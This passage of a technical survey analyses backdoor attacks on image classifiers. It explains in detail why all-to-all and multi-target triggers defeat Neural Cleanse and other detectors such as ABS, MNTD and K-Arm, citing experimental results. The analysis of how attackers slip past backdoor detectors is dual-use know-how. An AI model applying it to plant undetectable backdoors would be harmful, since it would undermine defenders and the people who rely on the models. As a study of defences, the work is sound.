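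Poisoning more of the training data does not always make an all-to-all attack more successful. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapted an all-to-one attack on spiking networks, which pass on information as brief pulses, to the all-to-all setting. On recordings of hand gestures, the adapted attack had an average success rate of about 64%, though this varied widely between models. Doubling the poisoning rate reduced the average to about 12%. Another attack, whose trigger varies from one input to another, had a success rate of zero in the all-to-all setting. These results may be specific to spiking networks, for which no all-to-all attack had been designed before.

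### Whether accuracy gives the attacker away

Wang and colleagues suggest that a network can probably hold only so many backdoors before its classification performance is likely to suffer, which would make an attack on every class easier to notice. They tested this by giving each target class a trigger with its own colour pattern. The networks for digits, traffic signs and the smaller face dataset, PubFig, could hold a trigger for every class without losing accuracy. Only the YouTube Face network, with 1,283 classes, reached a limit. Once more than 15.6% of its classes were targets, the average attack success rate fell noticeably, but a defender who doesn't know the triggers cannot observe that drop.

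An all-to-all attack adds only one trigger and has a similarly small effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* found that clean accuracy stayed within 0.5 percentage points of a clean model's 91.7%, with two, five or ten targets and poisoning rates from 0.2% to 1%. In some settings, the backdoored models were slightly more accurate than the clean one.

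Xiang and colleagues got similar results. Their all-to-all attacks lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 0.2 points, while their all-to-one attacks lowered it by nearly 0.5, so having more targets did not mean a larger loss. The biggest drop, 0.64 points, was on Imagenette. Even there, the backdoored models averaged 88.17%, above the least accurate clean model's 87.95%.

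## Why the outlier test fails when each class has its own trigger

Clean accuracy gives little sign that an attacker has targeted every class, so a defender who uses Neural Cleanse has to rely on the trigger norms. In a separate-trigger attack, each trigger sends inputs from every other class to its target, so the search for that target can find a small patch, as it would if the model had no other backdoor. But Neural Cleanse then looks for norms that are unusually small compared with the rest, so the test fails if every class has a similarly small norm.

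According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), most post-training detectors similarly rely on the target class having an extreme score relative to the other classes.

### Adding targets to the ten-class example

In the invented ten-class model, the single target class had a norm of 12 and an anomaly index of about 4.4. Suppose the attacker plants more triggers, and each new target replaces the clean class with the smallest norm. With three targets, the norms might be:

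11, 12, 14, 90, 95, 100, 104, 110, 118, 126

The median is still 97.5, but the MAD rises from 13 to 16.5. The smallest norm now has an index of 86.5 / 24.5, or about 3.5. The table shows what happens as the number of targets grows.

| Targets | Target norms | Clean norms | Median | 1.4826 × MAD | Index of smallest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 78 to 126 | 97.5 | 19.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 11, 12, 14 | 90 to 126 | 97.5 | 24.5 | 3.5 |
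| 4 | 11 to 14 | 95 to 126 | 97.5 | 36.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 11 to 15 | 100 to 126 | 57.5 | 68.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 11 to 16 | 104 to 126 | 15.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 11 to 20 | none | 15.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

With up to four targets, the median stays the same because the fifth and sixth values still belong to clean classes, but the MAD grows. Each new target adds a distance of about 85 to the list of distances from the median, so the middle of that list moves towards the larger distances of the clean classes with the most extreme norms. Between the first row and the third, the target norms hardly change, but the MAD, which scales their distance from the median, nearly doubles, so the index falls by almost half.

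With five targets, the median falls between the two groups. All ten classes are a similar distance from it, between 42.5 and 68.5, so no class stands out. With six, the median is a typical target norm, so the targets look normal and the four clean classes have anomaly indices between 15 and 19. Neural Cleanse ignores these four because it only flags norms below the median. A defender who read all ten norms would notice the two groups, but when all ten classes are targets, there is only one group.

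The breakdown point of an estimate, the share of bad values it can withstand, is one half for both the median and the MAD. A different measure of the centre would not solve the problem, because once most of the values come from targets, the values alone don't show which group is normal.

The anomaly index also stays the same if every norm is multiplied by the same number. Norms of 110, 120, 130 and so on up to 200 would give a largest index of 1.2, and so would norms of 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 20. The first list could easily come from a clean model, while the second comes from a model with a backdoor to every class. The lists differ only in that the second model's patches are all small, and Neural Cleanse discards this difference when it divides by the typical spread.

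### The limits that Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues also tested how many separate triggers their detector could handle in one model. It stopped working well before half of the classes were targets:

| Model | Classes | Most targets detected | Share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | about 8 | 18.6% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |
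| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |

The traffic-sign limit comes from anomaly indices averaged over ten rounds. The YouTube Face limit is harder to interpret because that model's triggers had already become less reliable once about 200 classes were targets.

The test fails before half of the classes are targets because the clean classes' norms vary. In a model without targets, half of the clean classes are farther from the median than the MAD. If 30% of the classes are targets, all of them far from the median, the MAD must exceed the distances of about 71% of the clean classes (0.5 / 0.7), so it reflects the more unusual clean classes instead of the typical ones. The median also moves down among the clean norms, closer to the targets' norms.

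The detector still caught the attack with four targets in the ten-class example because the clean norms there lie close together. If they were 60, 72, 82, 91, 100, 109, 118, 128 and 140 instead, a single target with a norm of 12 would have an index of 2.4. Replacing the smallest clean norms with targets as before gives a largest index of 2.1 with three targets and 1.5 with four, so the detector would miss the attack with four targets.

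As more classes become targets, their norms must lie further below the clean average for the test to flag them. Suppose the clean norms follow a normal distribution and the targets all have about the same small norm. By a rough calculation, a target's index exceeds 2 only if its norm is at least two standard deviations below the clean average when targets are very rare. The required gap rises to about 3.0 standard deviations when 19% of classes are targets, 4.2 at 30% and 6.7 at 40%. A norm cannot be negative, so the gap cannot be larger than the clean average. If the standard deviation is a third of that average, the gap cannot exceed three standard deviations, and the test fails beyond about 19% of classes, however small the triggers are. The limit for traffic signs is consistent with a spread of roughly this size.

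### Tests with many targets and with three

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) tests the extreme case on traffic signs, with 43 triggers for 43 classes. It covers four kinds of trigger. One hides text in the least significant bits of the pixel values, and the other three are patterns optimised to be small by different measures. Neural Cleanse flagged nothing in the four models, whose largest anomaly indices ranged from 1.22 to 1.80. The same experiments include single-target models for the three optimised patterns. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target in all three, but it also flagged a clean class in two of them. The network type, dataset and kinds of trigger were the same, so the number of targets is the most likely reason for the difference.

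In *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022) gave about 70% of the classes their own trigger in models for digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They used about 30% for YouTube Face because a higher share reduced accuracy. The triggers were small squares of random colours that worked anywhere in the image, with success rates between 96.7% and 100%. Neural Cleanse had an F1 score of zero on all four datasets, so it correctly flagged none of the attacked models. The YouTube Face result is consistent with the 29% limit that Wang and colleagues had found.

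This test was small, with one clean and two attacked models per dataset. Neural Cleanse also flagged all four clean models, so it was wrong about all twelve. Too many targets can explain the missed attacks but not the false alarms, which Wang and colleagues did not see in their own clean models. Differences between networks may be part of the reason. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) ran Neural Cleanse on clean traffic-sign models with two larger architectures, VGG19 and ResNet101, and it flagged both.

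Neural Cleanse had mixed results against an attack with only three triggers. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) hid one trigger in each of the red, green and blue channels of an image, each with a different target class. They call this an N-to-N attack. On CIFAR-10, the triggers had average success rates of 93% to 95%. Neural Cleanse missed the attack because the largest anomaly index was only 1.65, compared with 1.32 for a clean model. In a model trained on ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet, it correctly detected a backdoor but flagged classes 0, 2 and 7, while the true targets were 0, 1 and 2. The patches it computed for classes 0 and 2 looked nothing like the real triggers.

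The miss on CIFAR-10 probably has a different cause from the failures with many targets. Three small norms out of ten would normally produce an index well above 2, as in the ten-class example, unless the clean norms varied widely. Xue and colleagues' method chooses which blocks of pixels to alter based on each image's content, so one fixed patch may not be able to reproduce the trigger. The search may therefore have failed to find small patches for the targets.

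### Models with two classes

In a two-class model, even a single target makes up half of the classes, so most classes can never be clean. Qiu and colleagues prove that the anomaly index is then always the same number. Let the two trigger norms be a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is halfway between them:

(a + b) / 2

Both norms are at the same distance from this median:

(b − a) / 2

The MAD is the median of two equal distances, so it is also (b − a) / 2. Dividing one by the other leaves

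index = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

The norms cancel out. Norms of 12 and 120 give an index of 0.67, and so do norms of 119 and 120. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model as clean, whether it has no backdoor, one or two. (If the norms are exactly equal, the index is zero divided by zero.)

Two-class models are common. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) give the examples of diagnosing disease and judging whether a text is positive or negative. They add that outlier tests also become less accurate when a model has only a few classes, even if it has more than two, because there are too few norms from clean classes to establish a normal range.

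With three classes, the result depends largely on how close together the two clean norms are. If the target has a norm of 12 and the clean classes have norms of 90 and 110, the target's index is 2.6. If the second clean norm is 120 instead, the index drops to 1.8, even though the backdoor is the same. With a second target, the test misses the attack, because norms of 12, 14 and 110 give the smallest an index of 0.67.

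### What the search still finds

The outlier test discards information that the searches have already produced. In their traffic-sign models with several targets, Wang and colleagues found that every target class had a smaller trigger norm than every clean class, even after the anomaly index had become useless. The search also recovered the correct trigger for each target, as a patch that looked similar to the original. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect these patches by eye.

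A defender can also repair every class without first deciding which ones are backdoored. The repair briefly retrains the model on a tenth of the original training data, with reverse-engineered triggers added to a fifth of those images. When all 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, repairing all of them cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. Wang and colleagues report similar benefits for their other models. They also found that a filter based on the neurons that the recovered triggers activate could still catch most triggered images.

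Repairing a model without first showing that it has a backdoor can reduce its accuracy on clean inputs. In the traffic-sign model with one target, the repair reduced clean accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%. The defender also needs a lot of correctly labelled data, which someone who downloaded the model may not have. The repair also depends on recovering triggers that are close enough to the real ones. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* reports that the patches recovered for its triggers, which are mostly spread across the whole image, looked very different from the originals, and argues that this type of repair would not work against them.

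Small triggers still produce small norms, so an absolute size limit could detect an attack that gives every class its own trigger. The defender would flag any class whose norm fell below the limit, regardless of the other classes' norms. In the ten-class example, a limit of 50 pixels would flag all ten targets and none of the clean classes.

The limit is hard to choose. In the six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues first tested, the target's trigger norm ranged from 12 pixels for digits to 574 for one of the face recognisers, so a limit of 50 would miss three of them. Much of this difference comes from image size, as the six norms are all between 0.3% and 1.5% of the image. But the norms of clean classes also depend on the task, and there is no rule for how small they can get. Clean models can contain natural backdoors, which are small changes that move inputs from one class into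 another although nobody planted them.

Xiang and colleagues compared the norms of target and clean classes in two-class models made from 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and 20 pairs from each of five other datasets. Within one dataset and training setup, the two groups of norms were generally separate. No single limit worked for all the datasets, because both groups had larger norms when the images were larger. To set a limit, a defender needs clean models trained for the same task, on images of the same size and preferably with the same architecture, and has to run the same search on each. Holding the false alarm rate to 5% takes at least a few dozen such models, because fewer than 20 are not enough to estimate the norm that only 5% of clean models would fall below.

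Most defenders in the post-training setting have no reference models. An inspector checking whether a training company is honest is more likely to have them. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a consumer-protection authority that orders a model from such a company, knows the training data and method, and trains its own clean and backdoored models for comparison.

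Berta and colleagues tested semantic backdoors, where the trigger is an unrelated kind of picture instead of an added pattern, and they measured differences between models' outputs, not patch sizes. Their results still show how much reference models can help when every class is a target. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes were attacked, the detection rate of SODA, a detector that looks for an outlying class, was only 14 percentage points above its false alarm rate on ordinarily trained models and 21 points above it on models trained to resist adversarial examples. With 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, neither result is clearly better than guessing. A threshold calibrated on reference models separated the clean models from the backdoored ones perfectly with four of the five sets of test images. On the ordinarily trained models, the same method had made some mistakes when only one class was a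 target, so attacking every class made the backdoors easier to find.

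## Why the trigger search fails when one trigger targets every class

In an all-to-all attack, the search in Neural Cleanse fails because it looks for a small patch that moves images of all the other classes into the target, while the single trigger moves images of only one source class into each target. Such a small patch need not exist, so the trigger norms should resemble those of a clean model. When each class has its own trigger, the search still finds a small patch for every target, and only the outlier test fails.

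### One source class per target

In the four-class example, the trigger makes the model label cats as dogs, dogs as ships, ships as trucks and trucks as cats. Suppose a defender uses images of cats, dogs and trucks to search for a patch that makes the model label every image as a ship. The attacker's trigger succeeds on only a third of these images, because only the dogs get the ship label.

With K classes, the search for a target t uses images from K − 1 classes. If the defender has equally many images of each, and every class is the target of exactly one other, the trigger moves this share of them into t:

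1 / (K − 1)

A trigger that always works sends 11% of the images in the search to the target class when there are ten classes, 2.4% for the 43 traffic signs and 0.08% for a face recogniser with 1,283 people. Real triggers send slightly fewer because they sometimes fail on images from the source class. The patch triggers that Xiang and colleagues planted on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 91.4%, so they would send about 10.2% of the images to the target class.

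Neural Cleanse adjusts its search until the patch works on more than 99% of the images. The attacker's trigger falls far short of that because it sends only one source class to each target class. Even with an uneven set of images, it would reach the threshold only if that source class supplied more than 99% of them.

The same conclusion follows from the inequality behind Neural Cleanse, in which δ(i→t) is the size of the smallest change that moves all images of class i into class t. A change that moves the images of all other classes also moves those of each class, so

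δ(all→t) ≥ max δ(i→t), taken over every class i other than t

In an all-to-one attack, no term on the right can exceed the size of the trigger, |T|. In an all-to-all attack, this limit applies only to the class that the attacker maps to t. The trigger does not lower the other terms, and the patch must be at least as large as the largest of them.

### Why the search does not settle on the trigger

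The search moves towards patches with a lower average loss. Suppose that, with no patch, a ten-class model gives the candidate target class t a probability of 0.001 for every image. The average loss is then 6.9. If the trigger raises that probability to 0.95 for images of t's source class but leaves it at 0.001 for the other eight classes, the average loss falls only to about 6.1. A smudge that made the model give every class a probability of 0.1 would lower it to 2.3.

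The trigger can also interfere with a pattern that works. Suppose the search has found a pattern that makes the model classify every image as class t. Adding the trigger to this pattern would make the model treat the images as triggered images of t and classify them as G(t), the wrong class the attacker assigned to t. Steps that reduce the loss would therefore tend to remove the trigger from the pattern.

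Lowering the required success rate would let the trigger qualify, but it would also make a small norm weaker evidence of a backdoor. The requirement would have to fall to about 10% for ten classes and about 2% for 43. At that level, a patch in a clean model would also qualify if it moved only the images already closest to the target, such as cats that look like dogs, so the norms of clean classes would shrink too.

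### What the search returns instead

If the search cannot use the trigger, it has to find an ordinary universal adversarial perturbation, which can exist even in a model that nobody has attacked. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports that Neural Cleanse, run on backdoored models, could compute a pattern with a near-perfect success rate even for classes the attacker had not targeted. On CIFAR-10, the pattern for the class "airplane" resembled an airplane, and adding a likeness of the target class to every image is one way to get that class predicted without using the trigger.

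Lukas and Kerschbaum describe this as a failure of optimisation. Neural Cleanse minimises the same loss as a method for computing universal perturbations, so it can settle on one of those and miss the planted trigger. They studied attacks with a single target class, where a small patch that moves images from every other class into the target does exist, so a better search can help. It did when Tao and colleagues caught the four WaNet models that Neural Cleanse had missed.

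A better search for a patch that sends images of all classes to one target would not recover an all-to-all trigger, because that trigger moves only a small share of the images into any one target. The remedy that Lukas and Kerschbaum propose has the same limitation. They first repair the model, then look for a pattern that causes misclassification in the original but not in the repaired version. This steers the search away from universal perturbations that work on both models, but it still looks for one pattern per target class using images of all classes.

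### Large norms and small norms give the same verdict

The invented ten-class model had one target with a norm of 12 and nine clean classes with norms from 78 to 126. Suppose an attacker uses an all-to-all attack instead, and the search finds only ordinary perturbations. The norm of 12 might then become 72:

72, 78, 84, 90, 95, 100, 104, 110, 118, 126

The median is still 97.5 and the MAD is still 13. The smallest norm has an anomaly index of 25.5 / 19.3, or about 1.3, which is below the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse classifies the model as clean.

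The table compares this result with the earlier versions of the example. The last column counts the classes a defender would flag by looking for norms below 50 pixels instead of comparing classes with each other.

| Model | Trigger norms | Index of smallest norm | Classes below 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 12, then 78 to 126 | 4.4 | 1 |
| A separate trigger for every class | 11 to 20 | 1.2 | 10 |
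| All-to-all | 72 to 126 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Clean | 72 to 126 | 1.3 | 0 |

The two attacks on every class get almost the same index for different reasons. With separate triggers, the norms are small, so a suitable size limit could detect the attack. In the all-to-all attack, the norms contain no sign of the backdoor, so neither a size limit nor a different outlier test would help, and the defender has to change which images the search uses.

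Two-class models are an exception because 1 / (K − 1) equals 1 when K = 2. For example, an all-to-all attack on a medical classifier would swap "healthy" and "ill" whenever the trigger was present. The search for "ill" uses only images of healthy patients, and the trigger works on all of them if the attack is reliable. Both searches can therefore find a small patch. Neural Cleanse still reports the model as clean, but only because its anomaly index is always 0.67 for two classes. A limit on patch size could detect this attack. With three classes, the trigger moves only half of the images in each search into the target class, so finding the trigger no longer meets the search's requirement.

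### Trigger norms in models with several targets

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* partly tests the prediction that the norms are large. It plots trigger norms for CIFAR-10 models attacked with different numbers of target classes, using one trigger, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, and a poisoning rate of 5%. When there was only one target, its norm clearly stood out. With more than one, the norms were "relatively similar, without any clear outliers", and Neural Cleanse classified the models as clean.

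Norms that are similar across classes are not necessarily large, since those in a separate-trigger attack are similar but small. The paper's analysis compares classes only within each model, not against a clean model, so it does not directly show whether the norms are large.

Models with few targets provide indirect evidence that the norms are large under an all-to-all attack. In a model with two targets, the other eight classes are clean, and the attack gives no reason for their norms to be unusually small. If the two targets have norms similar to those eight, their norms are also of ordinary size, and the search has missed the trigger. A model with ten targets has no clean classes to compare with, so the plot shows only that its norms are similar. The inference that they are also large is fairly strong, because an all-to-all trigger moves even fewer source classes into each target than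 a two-target trigger does, which makes it harder for the search to use.

The norms in an all-to-all model may be even more alike than those in a clean one. Suppose a network first classifies the image and then, if the trigger is present, applies the attacker's map. A patch that makes the first step classify every image as "ship" will make the network output "truck" once the trigger is added. If the trigger covers nine pixels and does not overlap the patch, the norm for "truck" can be at most nine more than the norm for "ship". A class that is easy to reach therefore makes the next class in the map easy to reach too, so it stands out less. Real networks only approximate this, and the effect would be small when the trigger is large or the map is long.

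### How often Neural Cleanse flags all-to-all models

If the norms look like those of a clean model, Neural Cleanse should flag all-to-all models about as often as it flags clean ones. Xiang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse with 20 clean images per class and the usual threshold of 2. For most attacks, they trained ten models with a patch trigger and ten with an additive trigger on each dataset, and compared them with ten clean models.

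The table gives the percentage of models that Neural Cleanse flagged. In the attacks with a few class pairs, the trigger affected only some source classes, each with its own target. These attacks used two pairs on CIFAR-10, 20 on traffic signs and three on Imagenette.

| Images | Clean | All-to-one | A few class pairs | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 55 | 20 | 30 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 85 | 30 | 35 |
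| Imagenette | 10 | 85 | 30 | 15 |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged 4 of 10 clean models and 6 of 20 all-to-all models. The higher rate for clean models is probably due to chance, since so few models were tested.

Neural Cleanse appeared to do better on the traffic-sign models, where it flagged seven of 20 attacked models and one of ten clean ones. But if it were equally likely to flag either kind, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Even if the gap is real, the detector missed 13 of the 20 attacked models.

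For Imagenette, Xiang and colleagues left out the patch attacks, which were mostly unsuccessful, so only ten all-to-all models remain, all with additive triggers. A detector cannot flag 15% of ten models, so either the reported rate or the number of models must be wrong. One or two flagged models out of ten would still be close to the false alarm rate.

Neural Cleanse searches for patches, but its results on the all-to-one models suggest that additive triggers don't explain its poor result on Imagenette. It flagged 17 of the 20 all-to-one models, and only ten of the 20 had patch triggers, so it flagged at least seven of the ten with additive triggers. The same kind of trigger on the same images was much harder to detect when the attack had ten targets instead of one.

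Across the three datasets, Neural Cleanse flagged 45 of 60 all-to-one models (75%), 14 or 15 of 50 all-to-all models (about 29%) and six of 30 clean models (20%). It clearly works better on all-to-one attacks, which it was built to detect, while its results for all-to-all models are hard to distinguish from those for clean models.

### Two targets can be enough

The attacks with a few class pairs help separate the failure of the search from that of the outlier test. The outlier test can usually detect three small norms out of ten, as it did in the ten-class example. On Imagenette, however, Neural Cleanse flagged only 30% of the models with three class pairs, compared with 85% of the all-to-one models. This is probably because the targets did not have small norms, since the trigger moved only one of the nine other classes into each target. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate with two class pairs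 was 20%, half the false alarm rate.

Adding more pairs made little consistent difference. Across the three datasets, Neural Cleanse flagged 5% to 35% of models in every setting with more than one target. If a shortage of clean classes were the main cause, Neural Cleanse should have performed much better with two or three targets than with ten.

Several source classes can also share a target. If the attacker maps n source classes to t, the trigger sends n / (K − 1) of the images in the search to t. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* gives a CIFAR-10 example with two targets, in which the trigger makes the model classify cats, dogs and frogs as trucks, and the other seven classes as dogs. In the search for "dog", the trigger works on seven of the nine other classes, or 78% of the images. In the search for "truck", it works on three of nine, or 33%. Both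 rates are well below 99%, even though every class has a backdoor and there are only two targets.

In the same paper's tests with a poisoning rate of 5%, going from one target to two was enough to defeat Neural Cleanse. The tests measured the attack success rate before and after Neural Cleanse tried to detect and remove the backdoor, averaged over five runs:

| Targets | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
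|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| 8 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 86.4 |

The defence removed almost all of the backdoor when there was one target. With two or more targets, it had essentially no effect, and the results varied little between runs.

The defence did better against two targets when the attacker poisoned fewer images. At poisoning rates of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%, the attack's average success rate after Neural Cleanse was 35%, 45% and 30%. The standard deviations were between 30 and 36 points, which fits the paper's explanation that defences occasionally succeeded against two targets, though the paper gives no reason for those successes. Perhaps a random map sometimes sends most source classes to the same target, which makes the attack nearly all-to-one. Or a backdoor learned from few examples may be easier to erase, since the repair also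 retrains the model on clean images.

With ten targets, the benefit of Neural Cleanse was smaller or less certain. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attack success rate was 43.8% without a defence and 40.9% after Neural Cleanse. At 0.4%, the success rate after Neural Cleanse averaged only 43.4%, but the standard deviation was almost 22 points. At 0.6%, the success rate after Neural Cleanse was still 68.1%.

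An attacker with few poisoned images can partly compensate by choosing carefully which target each source class maps to. The paper's attack trains a separate model to measure which classes resemble each other, groups similar source classes, and assigns each group a target class that looks very different. With ten targets there is nothing to group, so only the choice of targets matters. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, choosing targets this way raised the attack's success rate after Neural Cleanse from 43.4% to 66.8%. Some of that gain comes from the backdoor being stronger before the defense is applied, so it does not show that the mapping makes the trigger harder to find.

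### A backdoor limited to one source class

An attack with one source class and one target class is another way to test the search separately from the outlier test. Every class except the target is clean, so a small norm for the target would stand out. The trigger can also be small, so the only false assumption is that the trigger works on every class other than the target.

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* reports such a test on traffic signs. All four models had source class 4 and target class 7. The trigger was hidden text in one model and an optimised pattern in each of the other three. The attacks succeeded on 93.8% to 97.4% of triggered images. Neural Cleanse missed the true target in all four models, flagging classes 0, 1 and 2 in three of them and classes 0 and 1 in the fourth.

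Neural Cleanse flagged the true target when the three optimised triggers worked on images of every class. One of them changed only 16 pixels, and the search recovered that trigger when it worked on all source classes but not when it worked on only one. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions had different target classes, but it is strong evidence that a small trigger and a majority of clean classes are not enough for the search to succeed.

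The harm from this error depends on what the defender does next. A defender who rejects any model with a flagged class would have rejected all four, but for the wrong reason. One who repaired only the flagged classes would have trained the model to resist patches the attacker never used, and could have left the real backdoor in place. The same few classes were flagged in all four models, which suggests that they are easy to reach on this task. If so, a clean model might fail the test too.

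Some backdoors aimed at one source class are easier to find than this argument suggests, because the trigger can also affect classes the attacker did not choose. Xiang and colleagues call this collateral damage and describe it as almost inevitable when there is only one backdoor pair. A network that has seen the trigger only on stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs may learn to label other signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs too. If this happens for most source classes, a small patch may again be enough to move nearly all images into the target class. All-to-all training works against this, because the poisoned images teach the network a different label for the trigger on each source class.

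## Other detectors and defences that assume a single target

Neural Cleanse fails on all-to-all attacks because it looks for a patch that sends images of every other class to one target. Many other defences use different evidence of a backdoor, such as unusual neurons or images that the network learns unusually fast. Most researchers developed and tested them on all-to-one attacks, and much of this evidence also weakens when the wrong label depends on the true class. The main tests are the 2023 comparison of detectors by Xiang, Xiong and Li and a 2025 comparison of methods that try to remove the backdoor.

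### The 2023 test of model detectors

Xiang and colleagues trained 280 backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Imagenette. They used five kinds of attack: all-to-one, all-to-all and three in between with only some class pairs. They included ten models for each combination of dataset, attack and trigger (patch or additive), but left out two unsuccessful patch attacks on Imagenette.

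Besides Neural Cleanse, they tested four existing detectors:

- ABS looks for neurons near the end of the network that strongly raise the score of one class. It then computes a trigger that activates those neurons and measures how often the trigger sends other images to that class. It scores each class separately, so it does not need a single target, but it does need a trigger that works whatever the image shows.
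- PT-RED, which Xiang, Miller and Kesidis proposed in 2019, computes an additive trigger for each class pair. Its search can therefore handle a trigger that works on one source class, but its final statistical test assumes that there is only one target class.
- MNTD trains many "shadow" models, some clean and some backdoored, and then trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. This does not require a single target in principle. In practice, it depends on which attacks the shadow models contain, and in this test they were all all-to-one.
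- K-Arm, the scanner from the TrojAI contests, searches for a small trigger for each target without knowing how many source classes the trigger affects. It compares the trigger's size with a threshold instead of with the other classes.

PT-RED sets its own threshold, here for a false alarm rate of 5%. ABS, MNTD and K-Arm have no practical way to set one without labelled models. Xiang and colleagues chose thresholds for them after seeing the scores, to catch as many attacked models as possible at a false alarm rate of about 5%. A defender with a single suspect model could not do this, so the results for these three detectors are optimistic.

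The table shows the percentage of attacked models that each detector flagged. Each percentage is based on 20 models, except those for the all-to-all attack on Imagenette, which are based on ten.

| Images and attack | ABS | PT-RED | MNTD | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 90 | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 20 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Traffic signs, all-to-one | 35 | 65 | 25 | 100 |
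| Traffic signs, all-to-all | 10 | 55 | 0 | 75 |
| Imagenette, all-to-one | 100 | 60 | 55 | 90 |
| Imagenette, all-to-all | 70 | 0 | 40 | 80 |

Every detector did worse on the all-to-all attack on every dataset. Across the three datasets, the detection rate fell from 75% to 26% for ABS, from 42% to 8% for MNTD, from 97% to 64% for K-Arm and from 60% to 40% for PT-RED. PT-RED also flagged 13 of the 30 clean models (43%), including eight of the ten for traffic signs, so an alarm from it was no evidence of an all-to-all attack.

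The result for ABS is expected, given how it works. Even if ABS reconstructs the attacker's trigger exactly, that trigger sends only about one in ten CIFAR-10 images to any given target class, so the class gets a low score. The exception is Imagenette, where ABS caught seven of the ten all-to-all models. It is unclear why, but false alarms can't explain it, because ABS flagged no more than one or two of the 30 clean models, a rate of about 5%.

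ABS also caught only 35% of the all-to-one attacks on traffic signs in the 2023 test, so some of its misses must have causes other than the number of targets. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) had reported detection rates above 90% in most of their own tests.

*MNTD's* poor results also have more than one cause. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced the method and describes it as making "no assumption on the attack strategy". It trains the shadow models on a wide range of attacks so that the second classifier will recognise new ones. Xiang and colleagues think its detection rate is low even on all-to-one attacks because the shadow models differ in architecture from the models under test. But this mismatch affects both kinds of attack, so it probably doesn't explain why the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 65% with two targets to 40% with five, 25%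 with eight and zero with ten. Training on all-to-all shadow models might help, though Xiang and colleagues doubt that any collection could cover all the possible maps from source to target classes. However, a classifier might not need to see every map to recognise what they have in common.

### Why K-Arm does better

Of the four detectors, K-Arm had the highest detection rate for all-to-all attacks on every dataset, tied with PT-RED on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues suggest this is because K-Arm can reconstruct a trigger that works on only one source class. An all-to-all attack amounts to several one-to-one backdoors that share a trigger, so finding any one of them is enough to detect the attack. K-Arm also doesn't need most classes to be clean, because it compares the trigger's size with a threshold.

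This would explain why K-Arm keeps working with many targets, but not why it gets worse as their number grows. More targets mean more backdoor pairs to find, yet on CIFAR-10 its detection rate fell from 100% with one target to 90% with two, 70% with five, 65% with eight and 45% with ten. On traffic signs it fell more slowly, to 75% with all 43 classes as targets.

One possible reason is that the trigger becomes less reliable as targets are added, more so on CIFAR-10 than on traffic signs. Xiang and colleagues warn that a search may fail to recover the trigger if the search requires a higher success rate than the real trigger achieves. The Imagenette results do not fit this explanation, because K-Arm detected eight of the ten models there even though the all-to-all trigger was least reliable on that dataset.

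K-Arm's advantage also depends on its threshold. Xiang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset and type of trigger, using models they knew to be clean or attacked. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) reports excellent results on models from the TrojAI contests, but the contests also supplied labelled examples. A defender without such examples could get a small trigger from K-Arm and still not know whether an attacker planted it.

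### Defences that remove the backdoor

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) tested five other defences in the same setting as Neural Cleanse, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after each defence, averaged over five runs. V&B ("the Victim and the Beneficiary") is a training method based on the same idea as Anti-Backdoor Learning.

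| Targets | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | V&B | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 12.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 4.6 | 46.6 | 5.9 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 43.0 | 71.5 |
| 8 | 87.4 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 68.8 | 51.6 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 72.5 | 5.8 |

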